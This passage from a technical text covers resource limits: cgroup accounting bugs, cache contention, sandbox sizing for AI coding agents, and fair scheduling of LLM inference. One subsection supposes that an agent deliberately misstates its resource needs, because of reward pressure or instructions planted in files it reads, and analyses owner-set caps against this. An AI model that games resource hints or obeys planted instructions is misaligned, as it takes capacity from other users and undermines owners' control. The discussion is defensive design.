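Yang and colleagues reported 53 bugs to the kernel's developers, who had confirmed 37 by the time of publication. The researchers submitted patches for all 37, of which 18 were already in the kernel and 19 were waiting. In one experiment, a single bug let a container with a 128 MB limit use up the host's 15 GB of memory, while the kernel counted less than 1.4 MB against that limit.

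Such gaps also cause trouble outside research. *When Linux Memory Accounting Goes Wrong* (Ahammed, 2021) describes machines at LinkedIn that ran out of memory and became unreachable even though cgroups limited the applications on them. *Enjoy the Free Lunch, Someone Paid for Us* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, August 2026) reports that small virtual machines can also use more memory and storage than the host attributes to them.

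### Contention for caches and memory bandwidth

Components can also slow each other down through hardware that ordinary quotas do not cover. Processor cores usually share the connection to main memory and a large cache of recently used data. If the plugin reads through a huge table, it pushes the service's data out of the cache and fills the connection with its own traffic.

Suppose a request to the service normally takes 10 ms of processor time, including 4 ms that the core spends waiting for memory. If contention triples the waiting time, the request takes 18 ms, even though the plugin has not exceeded any limit. The kernel counts the extra 8 ms as the service's processor time because it treats a core that is waiting for memory as busy.

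Hardware partitioning can reduce this contention. In *Time Protection*, Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2018) examined several methods while adding side-channel protection to seL4. Some of these methods also help against starvation.

Page colouring is one that needs no special hardware. In many caches, the address of a memory page determines which part of the cache can hold its data. Pages that use the same part have the same colour, and the operating system can give each component pages of different colours. A cache of size *S* with *w* ways (the number of places where it can put any given piece of data) and a page size of *P* has

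*S* / (*w* · *P*)

colours. A 16 MiB cache with 16 ways and 4 KiB pages has 256. If the plugin gets 64 of them, it can fill only 4 MiB of the cache and leaves 12 MiB to the service. The drawback is that colours divide main memory in the same proportion. On the example machine with 32 GiB, the plugin could use at most 8 GiB. That happens to match its limit, but a component that needs a lot of memory and little cache would be hard to accommodate.

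Intel's cache allocation technology divides the cache by ways instead, so the plugin could be limited to 4 of the 16 ways and still use any page of memory. A related Intel feature limits each core's memory bandwidth, but only approximately. Ge and colleagues considered it too imprecise to stop deliberate leaks. It may still be enough to prevent starvation, since the service needs most of the bandwidth, not an exact amount.

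The small caches inside each core usually have only one colour, so Ge and colleagues clear them whenever the core switches between components that must not share information. This prevents leaks but does not make the service faster, because the service has to reload its data after each switch. Giving the service its own cores avoids this reloading, but those cores still share the large cache and the connection to memory with the other cores.

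### An acceptance test

Because a correct configuration does not guarantee that the limits work, the owner should test them before installing the plugin. A stress program such as stress-ng, which can load one resource at a time, takes the plugin's place:

1. Run the service alone under a realistic load. Record its response times and the host's total use of processor time, memory and disk.
2. Start the stress program in the plugin's cgroup, with the plugin's limits, and have it use as much of one resource as it can.
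3. Measure the service again under the same load, and compare the host's totals with the sum of the charges to all cgroups.
4. Repeat this for each resource, including caches and memory bandwidth, and then for all of them together.

The comparison should use slow-case response times, such as the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of requests finish. If 2% of requests wait an extra 87.5 ms, the average rises by only 1.75 ms, but the 99th percentile rises to at least 87.5 ms.

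The load generator should send requests at fixed times, whether or not earlier ones have finished. At 100 requests per second, a two-second stall then delays about 200 requests. A generator that waits for each response before sending the next request would record the same stall as one slow request.

The stress program also has to reach the limit. The example plugin is capped at four cores, so the processor test needs at least five busy threads. The soft memory limit at 6 GiB may stop the program from reaching the hard limit at 8 GiB, so the owner should remove the soft limit for one run. If the counters in cpu.stat, memory.events and pids.events do not rise, the test has not shown that the corresponding limits work.

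Before testing, the owner decides what counts as a failure. For the invented results below, a test fails if 99th-percentile latency rises from 40 ms to more than 50 ms, or if uncharged memory grows by more than 0.5 GiB.

| Resource under stress | 99th percentile | Host memory in use | Sum of charges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (service alone) | 40 ms | 22.0 GiB | 21.2 GiB | Baseline |
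| Processor time | 47 ms | 22.1 GiB | 21.3 GiB | Pass |
| Memory, without the soft limit | 44 ms | 30.1 GiB | 29.2 GiB | Pass |
| Disk writes | 49 ms | 23.0 GiB | 22.1 GiB | Pass |
| Process slots | 43 ms | 22.3 GiB | 21.4 GiB | Pass |
| Memory bandwidth | 96 ms | 22.2 GiB | 21.4 GiB | Fail |
| A mixture of system calls | 42 ms | 27.0 GiB | 21.5 GiB | Fail |

At baseline, the host uses 0.8 GiB more memory than is charged to cgroups, because the kernel uses some memory itself. The memory test adds 8 GiB to the charges and 8.1 GiB to the host's total, so the kernel is charging nearly all of the test's memory to cgroups. In the last row, the service is still fast, but the gap between the host's total and the charges has grown to 5.5 GiB. If the stress program ran for longer, the host might run out of memory while every cgroup stayed below its limit.

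Host memory in use should include cached files, because the cgroup charges include them. Only the charges of top-level cgroups should be added up, since a parent's figure already includes its children's. The owner can compare processor time and disk traffic in the same way. If the disk receives 6 GB in a minute, charges totaling 5.9 GB show that the accounting is sound, while a total of 0.4 GB means the plugin's writes are probably bypassing io.max.

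To fix the memory bandwidth failure, the owner can set a hardware limit or move the plugin to another machine. For uncharged kernel memory, a newer kernel may already contain the fix, and a small virtual machine would confine most of the plugin's kernel records to the guest's fixed memory. The owner should rerun the whole test after applying any of these remedies and after any later kernel or hardware change.

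A stress program generates heavy load but does not search for gaps in the accounting, as a hostile component might. An owner who expects an attack should therefore choose a stronger boundary than a container, even if the container passes the stress test, and keep an alarm on the difference between the host's total resource use and the use that was charged.

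## Sizing limits for the tools that AI agents run

A coding agent's framework, the program that connects an AI model to a computer, spends much of its time waiting for the model, which often runs on somebody else's servers. The framework sends the model a task, such as fixing a bug, and the model replies with a tool call, such as a request to read a file or run the project's tests. The framework runs the tool in a sandbox on the owner's machine, sends the output back and waits for the next call. The sandbox uses almost no processor time during the wait, but when a compiler or test suite starts, the sandbox may need several cores and a few gigabytes of memory within seconds.

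The owner can limit such a sandbox with ordinary cgroup settings, but the right values are hard to know. For a plugin, the owner can measure realistic work and set the limits a little above the peak, but an agent chooses its commands as it runs and may choose different ones next time.

### Measurements of coding agents

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, measured 144 runs of Claude Code on software tasks from open-source projects. Of these, 111 used GLM-4.7-Flash on a local graphics processor. The other 33 repeated some of the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 in the cloud. Each run had its own container with no resource limits, on a machine with 24 cores and 128 GB of memory.

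The model took 26% of the total time with Haiku and 44% with GLM. The other 56–74% went to starting the container and the agent, and to running tools. (The paper's conclusion gives 55–60%, which does not match its own breakdown.) Much of that was start-up time, mostly because the container software had to adjust file ownership in images that averaged 3.5 GB. The non-model share might therefore be much lower in a different sandbox. Tools took about 42% of the time excluding start-up with Haiku, and 36% with GLM.

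Memory use had a steady base of about 185 MB, mostly for the framework, with short bursts on top. The size of a burst depended on the command. File searches added about 4.5 MB and Git commands about 13.5 MB, while one in twenty test runs with Haiku added more than 518 MB. The most extreme task, which involved a medical imaging library, averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB, then fell back to about 230 MB within seconds.

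The agents averaged 13% of one core with Haiku and 8% with GLM, so this machine would run out of memory long before it ran out of processor time.

Past runs were a poor guide to future ones. Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, and it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, with a different solution each time. Three runs of one task are weak evidence, but peak memory also ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB across tasks and was almost unrelated to the number of exchanges with the model. Many agents also repeated the same tests, up to 56 times in a row. Memory sometimes built up over these retries, by as much as 502 MB, so a limit that is high enough for the first attempt may be too low for later ones.

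### How many agents fit in 128 GB

Suppose every agent on a 128 GB machine behaves like the one working on the medical library. If the owner reserves 4 GB for each, the machine has room for 32 agents, and most of its memory is usually unused. If the owner reserves the average of 264 MB, about 480 agents fit. But if 264 MB is also the hard limit, the kernel will kill processes as soon as an agent runs a large test suite.

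Overcommitment, the bet that AWS Lambda makes with its functions, offers something in between. The owner lets each agent use up to about 4 GB but admits more than 32 of them. To see how far this can go, assume that an agent always uses either 230 MB or 4,060 MB. An average of 264 MB then means that it is at its peak 0.9% of the time. With *N* agents, the number that can peak together is

(128,000 − 230*N*) / 3,830, rounded down.

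If the peaks are independent of one another, ordinary probability gives the time during which too many agents peak at once:

| Agents | Peaks that fit at once | Average number peaking | Time with too little memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27 | 0.9 | Practically none |
| 300 | 15 | 2.7 | Less than a second per year |
| 400 | 9 | 3.6 | About 5 minutes per day |
| 480 | 4 | 4.3 | About 42% of the time |

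On these assumptions, the machine can run 300 agents almost as safely as 32. Beyond 300 agents, the risk rises steeply because each additional agent leaves less memory for the peaks. Since a peak lasts only a second or two, five minutes per day could mean that 400 agents run out of memory a hundred times a day or more.

The calculation fails if the peaks coincide. If the owner starts 100 copies of the same task at once, many of them will reach the test suite at about the same time, and the machine runs out of memory as soon as 28 do. If all the agents peak together, the machine can hold no more of them than it could with full reservations. Peaks can easily coincide in practice, since developers train agents by running many attempts at one task side by side, and a package server that comes back after an outage can release a hundred waiting installations at once.

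In *TenonAgent*, Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026) submitted bursts of recorded agent tasks to a small machine, using either a mixture of tasks or copies of a single task. With a mixture and no control over memory, the machine handled light loads, but delays and out-of-memory kills appeared as the load grew. Copies of a single task caused far more failures. Each failed task had to start again, which added to the load. Their own system, TenonAgent, holds back tool calls when memory is short and shuts down idle sandboxes whose state it can rebuild later. In one test with 8 GB of memory, a batch took 43.4 minutes without any control and 7.9 minutes with TenonAgent.

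Some agents need less careful sizing because their sandboxes use little memory. In the experiments in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), each sandbox used about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at its peak. Reserving peak memory for 512 sandboxes took 100 GB, or 5% of the machine's memory, so there was little reason to overcommit memory.

### The guarantee and the hard limit

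An owner who overcommits memory has to choose two values for each sandbox, the amount it is guaranteed and the amount at which the kernel kills it. In Kubernetes these are the memory request and the memory limit. Setting them equal is tempting because it looks tidy.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports how memory limits affected runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. When the team used each task's recommended memory as both the guarantee and the limit, infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of the attempts, partly because the kernel killed containers during brief spikes in memory use. Raising the limit to three times the recommendation reduced the error rate to 2.1%, and removing the limit reduced it to 0.5%.

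Raising the limit to as much as three times the recommendation made little difference to how many tasks the agents solved, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the success rate rose by almost 4 percentage points, while errors fell by only 1.6 points. With no limit, agents could solve some tasks with memory-intensive methods, such as installing a large set of data-analysis packages where a few lines of ordinary code would do. A tight limit therefore affects which solutions an agent can use, as well as how often it crashes.

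Anthropic recommends setting the guarantee and the limit separately, and choosing the gap between them by experiment. Terminal-Bench has since adopted this method. For version 4.0, its maintainers ran the tasks with ample spare capacity, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. The same approach works for an owner's agents, provided the trial includes the largest builds and test suites those agents are likely to run.

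The 128 GB machine could admit 320 agents if each had a guarantee of 400 MB and a limit of 4 GB. The limits would add up to ten times the machine's memory, so the owner would need a plan for when too many agents reach peak memory use at once.

### A cgroup for each tool call

A single limit for the whole sandbox treats the framework and its tools alike. When a test suite grows too large, the kernel may take memory from the framework or kill it. The framework often holds the conversation with the model, so its death can destroy several minutes of work. Zheng and colleagues therefore built AgentCgroup, a prototype that gives each tool call a cgroup of its own inside the agent's:

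1. The agent can attach a hint to a command, such as "memory:high" for a test suite or "memory:low" for reading a file.
2. A small wrapper program intercepts the command, creates a child cgroup for it and uses the hint to set the soft memory limit.
3. If memory runs short, eBPF programs in the kernel slow the command's allocations. If that is not enough, they freeze it.
4. When the command ends, the wrapper records its peak memory and running time and removes the cgroup.
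5. If the kernel killed the command, or slowed it too much to be useful, the wrapper adds an explanation to the error output. The model might then decide to run 20 tests at a time instead of 2,000.

The last step relies on an agent's ability to read an out-of-memory message and try a method that uses less memory. Few other programs can do this. An ordinary build script that runs out of memory will fail the same way every time.

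A supervisor outside the kernel can act in time to control a command's memory use if the soft limit is a few hundred megabytes below the hard one. Zheng and colleagues put the enforcement in the kernel because they consider such a supervisor too slow, since it needs tens of milliseconds to notice pressure and change a limit. But at the fastest growth they measured, 3 GB per second, a command adds only 150 MB in 50 ms. AgentCgroup's memory controls also depend on kernel patches that are still under review, while an owner can already create a cgroup for each command, set its ordinary limits and have a supervisor watch it.

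To test the AgentCgroup prototype, Zheng and colleagues replayed the memory use of three agents at 50 times the original speed. The high-priority agent peaked at 421 MB and the two low-priority agents at 406 MB each, or 1,233 MB in total. With 1,100 MB available, the unmodified kernel killed one of the low-priority agents. AgentCgroup delayed the low-priority agents' memory allocations 239 times, and all three agents finished. The high-priority agent took 2.8% longer. With 1,300 MB available, AgentCgroup reduced the 95th-percentile latency of the high-priority agent's memory requests from 71 ms to about 50 ms.

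The test was small and involved no model, so it could not show whether agents give accurate hints or make good use of the error messages.

Slowing a command also helps only if another one finishes and releases its memory. If every command is partway through and needs more memory, they can all get stuck, like the ten programs that filled the process table while each still needed a few more slots. Zhang and colleagues found that AgentCgroup took 293.4 minutes on the batch that took 43.4 minutes with no control. AgentCgroup competes with their own system, so the figure calls for some caution, but a long stall is to be expected when slowed commands keep their memory.

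### When an agent misstates its needs

Zheng and colleagues call the hints advisory and rely on the error messages to correct underestimates. They do not discuss agents that deliberately misstate their needs. An agent might do this because its training rewarded it for finishing quickly, or because somebody planted instructions in a file or web page it read. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that an agent's protections should hold even if the model is completely untrustworthy. By that standard, the owner has to ask what a false hint could achieve.

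| What the hint decides | An agent that always overstates | An agent that always understates |
|---|---|---|
| A command's limit within the agent's own cap | Can use its whole cap, as it could anyway | Slows or crashes its own commands |
| When a command may start | Keeps others waiting for memory it does not use | Starts early, then takes memory that others need |
| Whom to slow when memory runs short | Stays fast at the others' expense | Slows down before the others |

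Only the use in the top row is safe for the other agents. The owner sets a hard limit on the agent's cgroup, along with a processor weight and a process limit, and the hint only divides that allowance among the agent's own commands. If an agent with a 4 GB cap starts ten commands and declares "memory:high" for all of them, they still share 4 GB. The cap also covers commands that don't go through the wrapper.

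Hints can still help decide when to start a command if the declared amount becomes that command's hard limit. An agent that declares 256 MB and then needs 4 GB would lose its own command rather than someone else's. To discourage overstatement, the owner could deduct from the agent's budget based on the declared amount. A command declared at 4 GB that runs for a minute would use up 240 gigabyte-seconds, even if it needed less memory. The wrapper already records each command's actual peak, so the owner can also look for agents whose hints are consistently wrong.

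No hint should decide whom to slow down. The owner knows which agents matter most and can set their priorities directly.

### Waiting for capacity before a tool runs

All these methods start a tool first and deal with any shortage afterwards, which is too late for some work. For example, an agent trying to speed up a program will time each version and keep the fastest. If other sandboxes take four of its ten cores during a trial, the agent may reject a good version because it seemed slow.

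An agent needs each tool to take the same time and return the same result as it would with its full allowance and no competition. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) call this property tool-call fidelity in *TideSand*. To measure it, they ran each recorded tool call five times on a machine with reserved resources and took the slowest time as the reference. A call on the shared machine kept its fidelity if it took less than 10% longer than the reference time. They left out calls whose reference time was under a second.

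Reserving everything would preserve fidelity but is expensive. Li and colleagues found that sandboxes accounted for 16% to 74% of the cost of running Terminal-Bench 4.0, depending on the model's price. They built TideSand to share a machine among more agents without distorting their measurements. It relies on agents being unable to tell a delayed tool call from a slow model.

The agent's requests to the model pass through a proxy on the host. When the model replies with a shell command, the proxy holds back that part of the reply until the machine has enough free capacity, so a waiting command has not started and uses no resources. File reads and edits go through without waiting for processor capacity.

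To estimate how many cores a command will need, TideSand takes the highest peak among the sandbox's last three substantial calls. If that is at least half of the sandbox's limit, it sets aside the whole limit. The command may start if

*U* + *P* + *r* ≤ 0.7 *C*,

where *C* is the number of cores, *U* is the number in use, *r* is the amount set aside for the new command and *P* is what recently started commands have been promised but are not yet using. Without *P*, ten commands that arrived together would all see the same free cores.

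Suppose the machine has 56 cores, so the threshold is 39.2. The sandboxes are using 24 cores, and a command that started two seconds ago has yet to use 6 of the 8 cores set aside for it. The next command comes from a sandbox with a limit of 8 cores and a recent peak of 5, so TideSand sets aside all 8. The total is 24 + 6 + 8 = 38, which is below the threshold, so the command starts. Another like it would bring the total to 46, so it has to wait. A one-core command behind it can start because it would bring the total to 39.

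This keeps the cores busy, but a steady stream of small commands could delay a large one for a long time. TenonAgent therefore gradually reserves more of the memory budget for the large command that has waited longest.

TideSand applies a similar rule to the traffic between the processor and main memory. It stops admitting new sandboxes when memory use reaches 80% of capacity. If use passes 90%, it takes the sandboxes that are waiting for the model's reply, largest first, and moves most of their memory to swap space on disk. When the model replies, the proxy holds the tool call while the kernel reads that memory back, so the tool does not lose time to disk reads.

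The estimates are sometimes wrong, so TideSand can also undo a command. It checkpoints some sandboxes before they run commands that could cause a spike. If processor use or memory traffic stays above 85% of capacity for three seconds, it stops the checkpointed commands that have exceeded their estimates the most, restores their sandboxes and reruns the commands later. In the tests, it saved checkpoints for 0.6–2.9% of calls and rolled back at most 0.44%, with a processor overhead below 2%.

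Like a database rollback, this method cannot undo a message that the command has already sent, and running the command again would send a second one. An owner who uses it should therefore exclude commands that can change anything outside the sandbox.

### How TideSand compared with overcommitment

Li and colleagues recorded agents that used Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on three benchmarks, then replayed the same tool calls under each policy. The sandboxes shared 56 cores and 112 GiB of memory. On AlgoTune, where agents try to make numerical programs faster, each sandbox was entitled to 8 cores and 16 GB, so only seven could run at a time under strict reservation.

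TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as strict reservation, with similar fidelity. Its fidelity was 7–44% higher than that of overcommitting policies with similar throughput. Simple overcommitment sometimes had higher throughput, but it slowed down many of the tools. In one run, it admitted nearly all the work within an hour and kept every core fully busy for the next hour.

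The effect on scores was even larger. Li and colleagues used the benchmark to rescore the agents' final programs for 32 AlgoTune tasks under different policies. The measured reward was 77% higher on average under overcommitment than in the strictly reserved run, and 4% lower on average under TideSand. A second strictly reserved run averaged 1% higher than the first.

The programs were identical, so the 77% rise does not mean that overcommitment improved them. AlgoTune's reward depends on measured running times, and contention can raise or lower the reward. The standard deviation was 278%, so a few very large errors probably account for much of the average. Because the agents' actions were fixed, the test does not show how often a distorted measurement would have led an agent to choose a worse program.

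AgentCgroup did poorly in this comparison, with fidelity between 52% and 84%, but Li and colleagues did not test its full design. They could not create a cgroup for each tool call in their container system, so their version applied its limits to the whole sandbox. It also guessed the hints from the commands and raised them automatically after 30 seconds of slowing, whereas a live agent could have reacted to the error message. The results therefore show the harm from slowing tools that are already running, but do not settle whether separate cgroups for tool calls are worthwhile.

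The choice between the two approaches depends on the work. If an agent only needs its tests to pass, a slow test run does little harm, and cgroups with a good hard limit are simpler to set up. If the agent measures speed, delaying its tools is better than slowing them. TideSand needs the limits in either case, because an agent can leave a program running in the background while the agent waits for the model, and the proxy cannot delay a program that has already started.

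### What agent products document

Documented limits vary widely among agent products, and some products run tools without a sandbox unless the user turns one on. Pirch and colleagues found this default in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that works with its user's files and accounts, and in Nanobot, a smaller alternative. A runaway tool in such an agent can use any resource available to the user's account.

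IronClaw, a version of the same idea with more emphasis on security, runs tools as WebAssembly, so the agent's own program can restrict which files and web addresses each tool can reach. A WebAssembly runtime can also cap a tool's memory and stop it with fuel or epochs, which gives every call its own limits without a cgroup. However, IronClaw uses WebAssembly only for tools that it calls directly. Tools that it reaches through an MCP server, a separate program that offers tools to agents over a standard protocol, run outside WebAssembly and need their own limits. WebAssembly also suits small tools, such as a weather lookup, better than a coding agent's compilers and test suites, which are ordinary Linux programs.

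Companies that rent out sandboxes for agents often overcommit their hardware. According to Li and colleagues, E2B assigns physical memory to a sandbox only when the sandbox first uses it, so the advertised size is an upper limit that isn't reserved in advance. Modal lets customers set a guaranteed amount of processor time and a higher maximum, and a sandbox can use the difference when the host has spare capacity. A customer who times programs on Modal should set the guarantee and the maximum to the same value, or the results may depend on what other sandboxes on the host are doing.

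AI developers also run sandboxes for their own training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes DSec, a platform that serves millions of sandboxes at once, and reports that agents in training often crash their environment accidentally. DSec overcommits too, admitting a sandbox whenever a machine has enough measured capacity.

A stated limit may also have no effect. *AOS-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents manage a stream of tasks, tells each agent that its container has 4 cores and 8 GB of memory. The processor limit is a cgroup quota of 400 ms of CPU time per 100 ms period. The container's settings also list the 8 GB limit, but nothing enforces it, and some containers exceeded it. An owner can check whether a memory limit works in a minute by running a program that tries to fill 9 GB.

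## Limiting an AI model's own computation

Limits on an agent's sandbox do not apply to the model that directs the agent, because the model usually runs on other machines, whose graphics processors often serve other clients too. An agent whose sandbox is nearly idle can still run up a large bill or slow down the model for everyone else.

### What a model uses to produce an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and handles each request in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the input tokens together. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it, so every output token takes a complete pass through the model.

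Suppose a model has 70 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At 2 bytes each they take up 140 GB, so the owner spreads them over four graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each. Producing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, which the processors can do in well under a millisecond. But they also have to read all the weights from memory, which takes about 10 ms. Servers therefore combine requests from many clients into a batch, so that reading the weights once produces a token for each request.

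The model also stores some data about every token in a conversation, so that it does not have to process the earlier text again for each new token. The size of this key-value cache in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens.

Layers are the model's successive processing stages. In each layer, every key-value head stores two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value, and the head size is the length of each list. With 80 layers, 8 heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number, one token takes

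2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

or about 0.33 MB. A conversation of 100,000 tokens takes 33 GB.

These are the dimensions of Llama-3-70B, which Meta released in 2024. At 128,000 tokens, its cache reaches about 42 GB. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) compares this with the 80 GB of memory on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor. The model's 64 attention heads share the 8 sets of keys and values. If each head had its own set, the cache would take 336 GB.

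The four processors have at most 180 GB left after loading the weights. That is enough for five conversations of 100,000 tokens or almost 550 conversations of 1,000 tokens, so one client with five long documents can leave no memory for hundreds of clients with short questions. Long conversations also slow down the whole batch, because each pass reads their caches as well as the weights. Five 100,000-token conversations would more than double the time per pass.

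The same number of tokens takes very different amounts of memory on different models:

| Model | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 104.9 GB |
| Llama-3-70B | 41.9 GB |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8 GB |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 8.8 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 8.4 GB |

The first four figures come from *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026). DeepSeek-V2 stores one compressed list per layer instead of separate keys and values for each head. Qwen3.6-27B has 64 layers, but only 16 of them store keys and values for every token, so *Minima-KV* (2026) uses 16 as the number of layers in the formula. The others keep a fixed amount of data however long the text is. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) calculates that a million tokens would need between 1.9 and 305 GiB across 15 designs. An owner who limits tokens to protect memory therefore has to set a separate limit for each model.

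### Enforced limits and instructions to the model

A model cannot produce a token unless the server runs another pass. The server can therefore count tokens and stop at a limit without the model's cooperation, just as a kernel can refuse to create another process. Some settings that look like limits are only instructions to the model about how much to do, and the model can exceed them.

| Limit | What it covers | Enforced outside the model? |
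|---|---|---|
| Output cap | Tokens generated in one request, including reasoning | Yes, by the server |
| Effort level | How thoroughly the model reasons | No |
| Task budget | Tokens for a whole task, including tool results | No |
| Rate limit | An organisation's requests and tokens per minute | Yes, by the provider |
| Turn limit | Rounds of tool calls in one run | Yes, by the agent's framework |
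| Spending cap | The cost of a run, a session or a month | Yes, by the framework or the provider |

Many models generate reasoning tokens to work through a problem before they write the visible answer. OpenAI bills these tokens as output and counts them towards the output cap. If the cap is too low, the model may use it all on reasoning, and the customer pays without receiving an answer. OpenAI recommends initially allowing at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and the answer.

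Anthropic used to let customers set a separate maximum for reasoning tokens. According to Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning*, a guide to running agents with Docker's software, Claude Opus 4.6 and several later models reject such a maximum and accept only an effort level. The model decides how much to reason at that level, and only the output cap is a firm limit. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown of remaining tokens that the model can see, but calls it "a soft hint" and also relies on the output cap for enforcement.

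A rate limit covers all of an organisation's traffic. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists Start-tier limits for Claude Opus 5.5 of 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens per minute. A customer who sends all 4,000 requests can average only 100 output tokens per request. The allowances refill continuously through token buckets, which Firecracker also uses for disks. Anthropic describes the limits as maximums, not guaranteed minimums, so they reserve no capacity for the customer.

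Providers also differ in when they count tokens. Anthropic counts output tokens as the model produces them, so a high output cap does not reduce the number of requests a customer can send. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, each request counts as the larger of its output cap and an estimate based on the length of its text. If the limit is 150,000 tokens per minute, six requests with output caps of 25,000 use it all up, even if each answer is only 500 tokens long. Counting in advance keeps customers from exceeding the limit, but it also rejects requests the server could handle.

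For most models, Anthropic doesn't count input tokens read from a cache toward its limits on tokens per minute. A question about a cached 100,000-token document therefore counts as only a few tokens. Answering it also takes little new computation, but on a model like the one above, the document still takes up 33 GB of memory while the model answers. Tokens per minute are thus a better measure of computation than of memory.

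Spending caps are less exact than output caps. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which only send a message, from hard limits, which make further requests fail. A hard limit takes effect with a delay, so the bill can slightly exceed it. A dollar cap also allows more computation when prices fall.

Turn limits are the crudest of these measures, because one turn might read a ten-line file while another might generate 50,000 tokens of reasoning and run a test suite. A turn limit stops an agent that repeats the same failing step forever, but the number of turns is a poor measure of cost. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* documents a toolkit for building agents in which both the turn limit and the dollar cap are off by default. A customer who wants these limits has to turn them on and, because the toolkit runs on the customer's machine, prevent the agent from changing the toolkit's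 settings.

### Sharing a model when nobody knows how long an answer will be

Weighted shares would waste less capacity than rate limits, but they are harder to apply to a language model than to a processor. The length of an answer is unknown when the server accepts a request, and interrupting a request usually has more overhead than interrupting a process in an operating system.

The virtual token counter, which Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, introduced, deals with this by charging for each token as the model produces it:

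1. The server keeps a counter for every client.
2. When there is room in the batch, it takes the oldest request from the waiting client with the lowest counter.
3. It immediately adds the cost of that request's input tokens to the counter.
4. After each pass, it adds the cost of the new output token from every running request.
5. When a client with no waiting requests sends a new one, the server raises its counter to at least the lowest among the waiting clients.

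Suppose a server counts each input token as 1 unit of service and each output token as 2. Each of client A's requests has 1,000 input and 500 output tokens, for a total of 2,000 units. Each of client B's has 100 input and 50 output tokens, for a total of 200. If both clients always have requests waiting and the server divides service equally, it completes about ten of B's requests for each of A's. If it alternated between their requests instead, A would get ten times as much service as B.

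The fifth step stops clients from saving up unused service. Without this step, if client C had been idle all morning and had a counter of 5,000 while the others had reached 500,000, C could take every new place in the batch until it caught up.

The shares are not exactly equal at every moment. A client may get many requests into the batch before their output shows up in its counter, and these requests run to the end. Sheng and colleagues proved that two clients who both have requests waiting throughout a period receive amounts of service that differ by at most

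2 × max(*w*ₚ · *L*, *w*_q · *M*),

where *w*ₚ and *w*_q are the costs of an input and an output token, *L* is the longest permitted input and *M* is the number of tokens that fit in the batch. With the costs above and room for 10,000 tokens, the difference is at most 40,000 units, whether the clients wait for a minute or a day. Sheng and colleagues also proved that any scheduler that never interrupts requests or leaves usable room empty can be forced into a gap of *w*_q · *M*, here 20,000 units.

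That guarantee concerns the amount of service, and it allows long delays. For a client with nothing waiting or running, the corresponding bound on the time before its next request starts is

2 × (*n* − 1) × max(*w*ₚ · *L*, *w*_q · *M*) / *a*,

where *n* is the number of clients and *a* is the server's lowest speed. With 11 clients and a speed of 2,000 units per second, the bound is 200 seconds. The usual wait would be much shorter, but a person waiting for a reply might give up long before the guarantee expired.

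Two later systems address different weaknesses of the counter. *Equinox* (2025) addresses the problem that equal numbers of tokens can use very different amounts of hardware resources, as the five long documents did. It keeps two counters for each client, one for fairness to users and one for resource use. To calculate them, it has to predict figures that are not available in advance.

FairInference, the system described in *Token Latency Fairness* (Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2026), instead sets a deadline for each token. It estimates when a client would receive the token if the client had a fixed fair share of the hardware to itself, then adds a tolerance *δ*. If the client would receive its first token after 2 seconds and its hundredth after 7, a tolerance of 1 second gives deadlines of 3 and 8 seconds, so the delay cannot build up from one token to the next. The guarantee covers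 only clients that stay within their fair share.

FairInference gives priority to clients who are close to a deadline or below their share. It also protects part of their key-value caches. An ordinary server may discard a quiet client's cache to make room for a busy client's, and must then recompute it or fetch it from slower storage. FairInference compares the time needed to restore the cache with *δ* to decide how much of it must never be discarded.

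Bali and colleagues tested a client with a steady, moderate workload beside one with very high demand. The steady client received its first token after 3.2 seconds under FairInference. The delay was 28 times as long, or about 90 seconds, under the virtual token counter, and 66 times as long under SGLang, a widely used server without fair scheduling. The results show that a fair amount of service over time does not guarantee a prompt reply, but the test was small, with only two clients, and Bali and colleagues estimated the performance of separate hardware from a model instead of measuring it.

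### Dividing a graphics processor

Several models can share one graphics processor if the owner splits its hardware between them or has them take turns. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature splits some data-centre processors into as many as seven instances, each with its own computing units, cache and memory. An H100 with 80 GB can provide two 40 GB instances, each with three sevenths of the computing units, leaving one seventh idle. A runaway program in one instance cannot take memory or computing units from the other, but both share the processor's power supply and its connection to the host.

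With time-slicing, programs take turns using the whole processor. A model that produces a token every 30 ms when running alone would take roughly 60 ms per token beside an equally busy program, and would return to 30 ms when that program stopped. Each program has its own address space, so it cannot read the other's data. But time-slicing doesn't limit how much memory either program takes, so one can fill all 80 GB and leave the other unable to start. A serious fault may also force a reset that stops both.

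| | Hardware partition | Time-slicing | One server with a fair scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it separates | Programs | Programs | Clients of one model |
| Computing units | Fixed part for each | All of them, in turn | Shared in each batch |
| Memory | Fixed part for each | No cap | The server decides what to keep |
| Idle capacity | Wasted | Others can use it | Others can use it |

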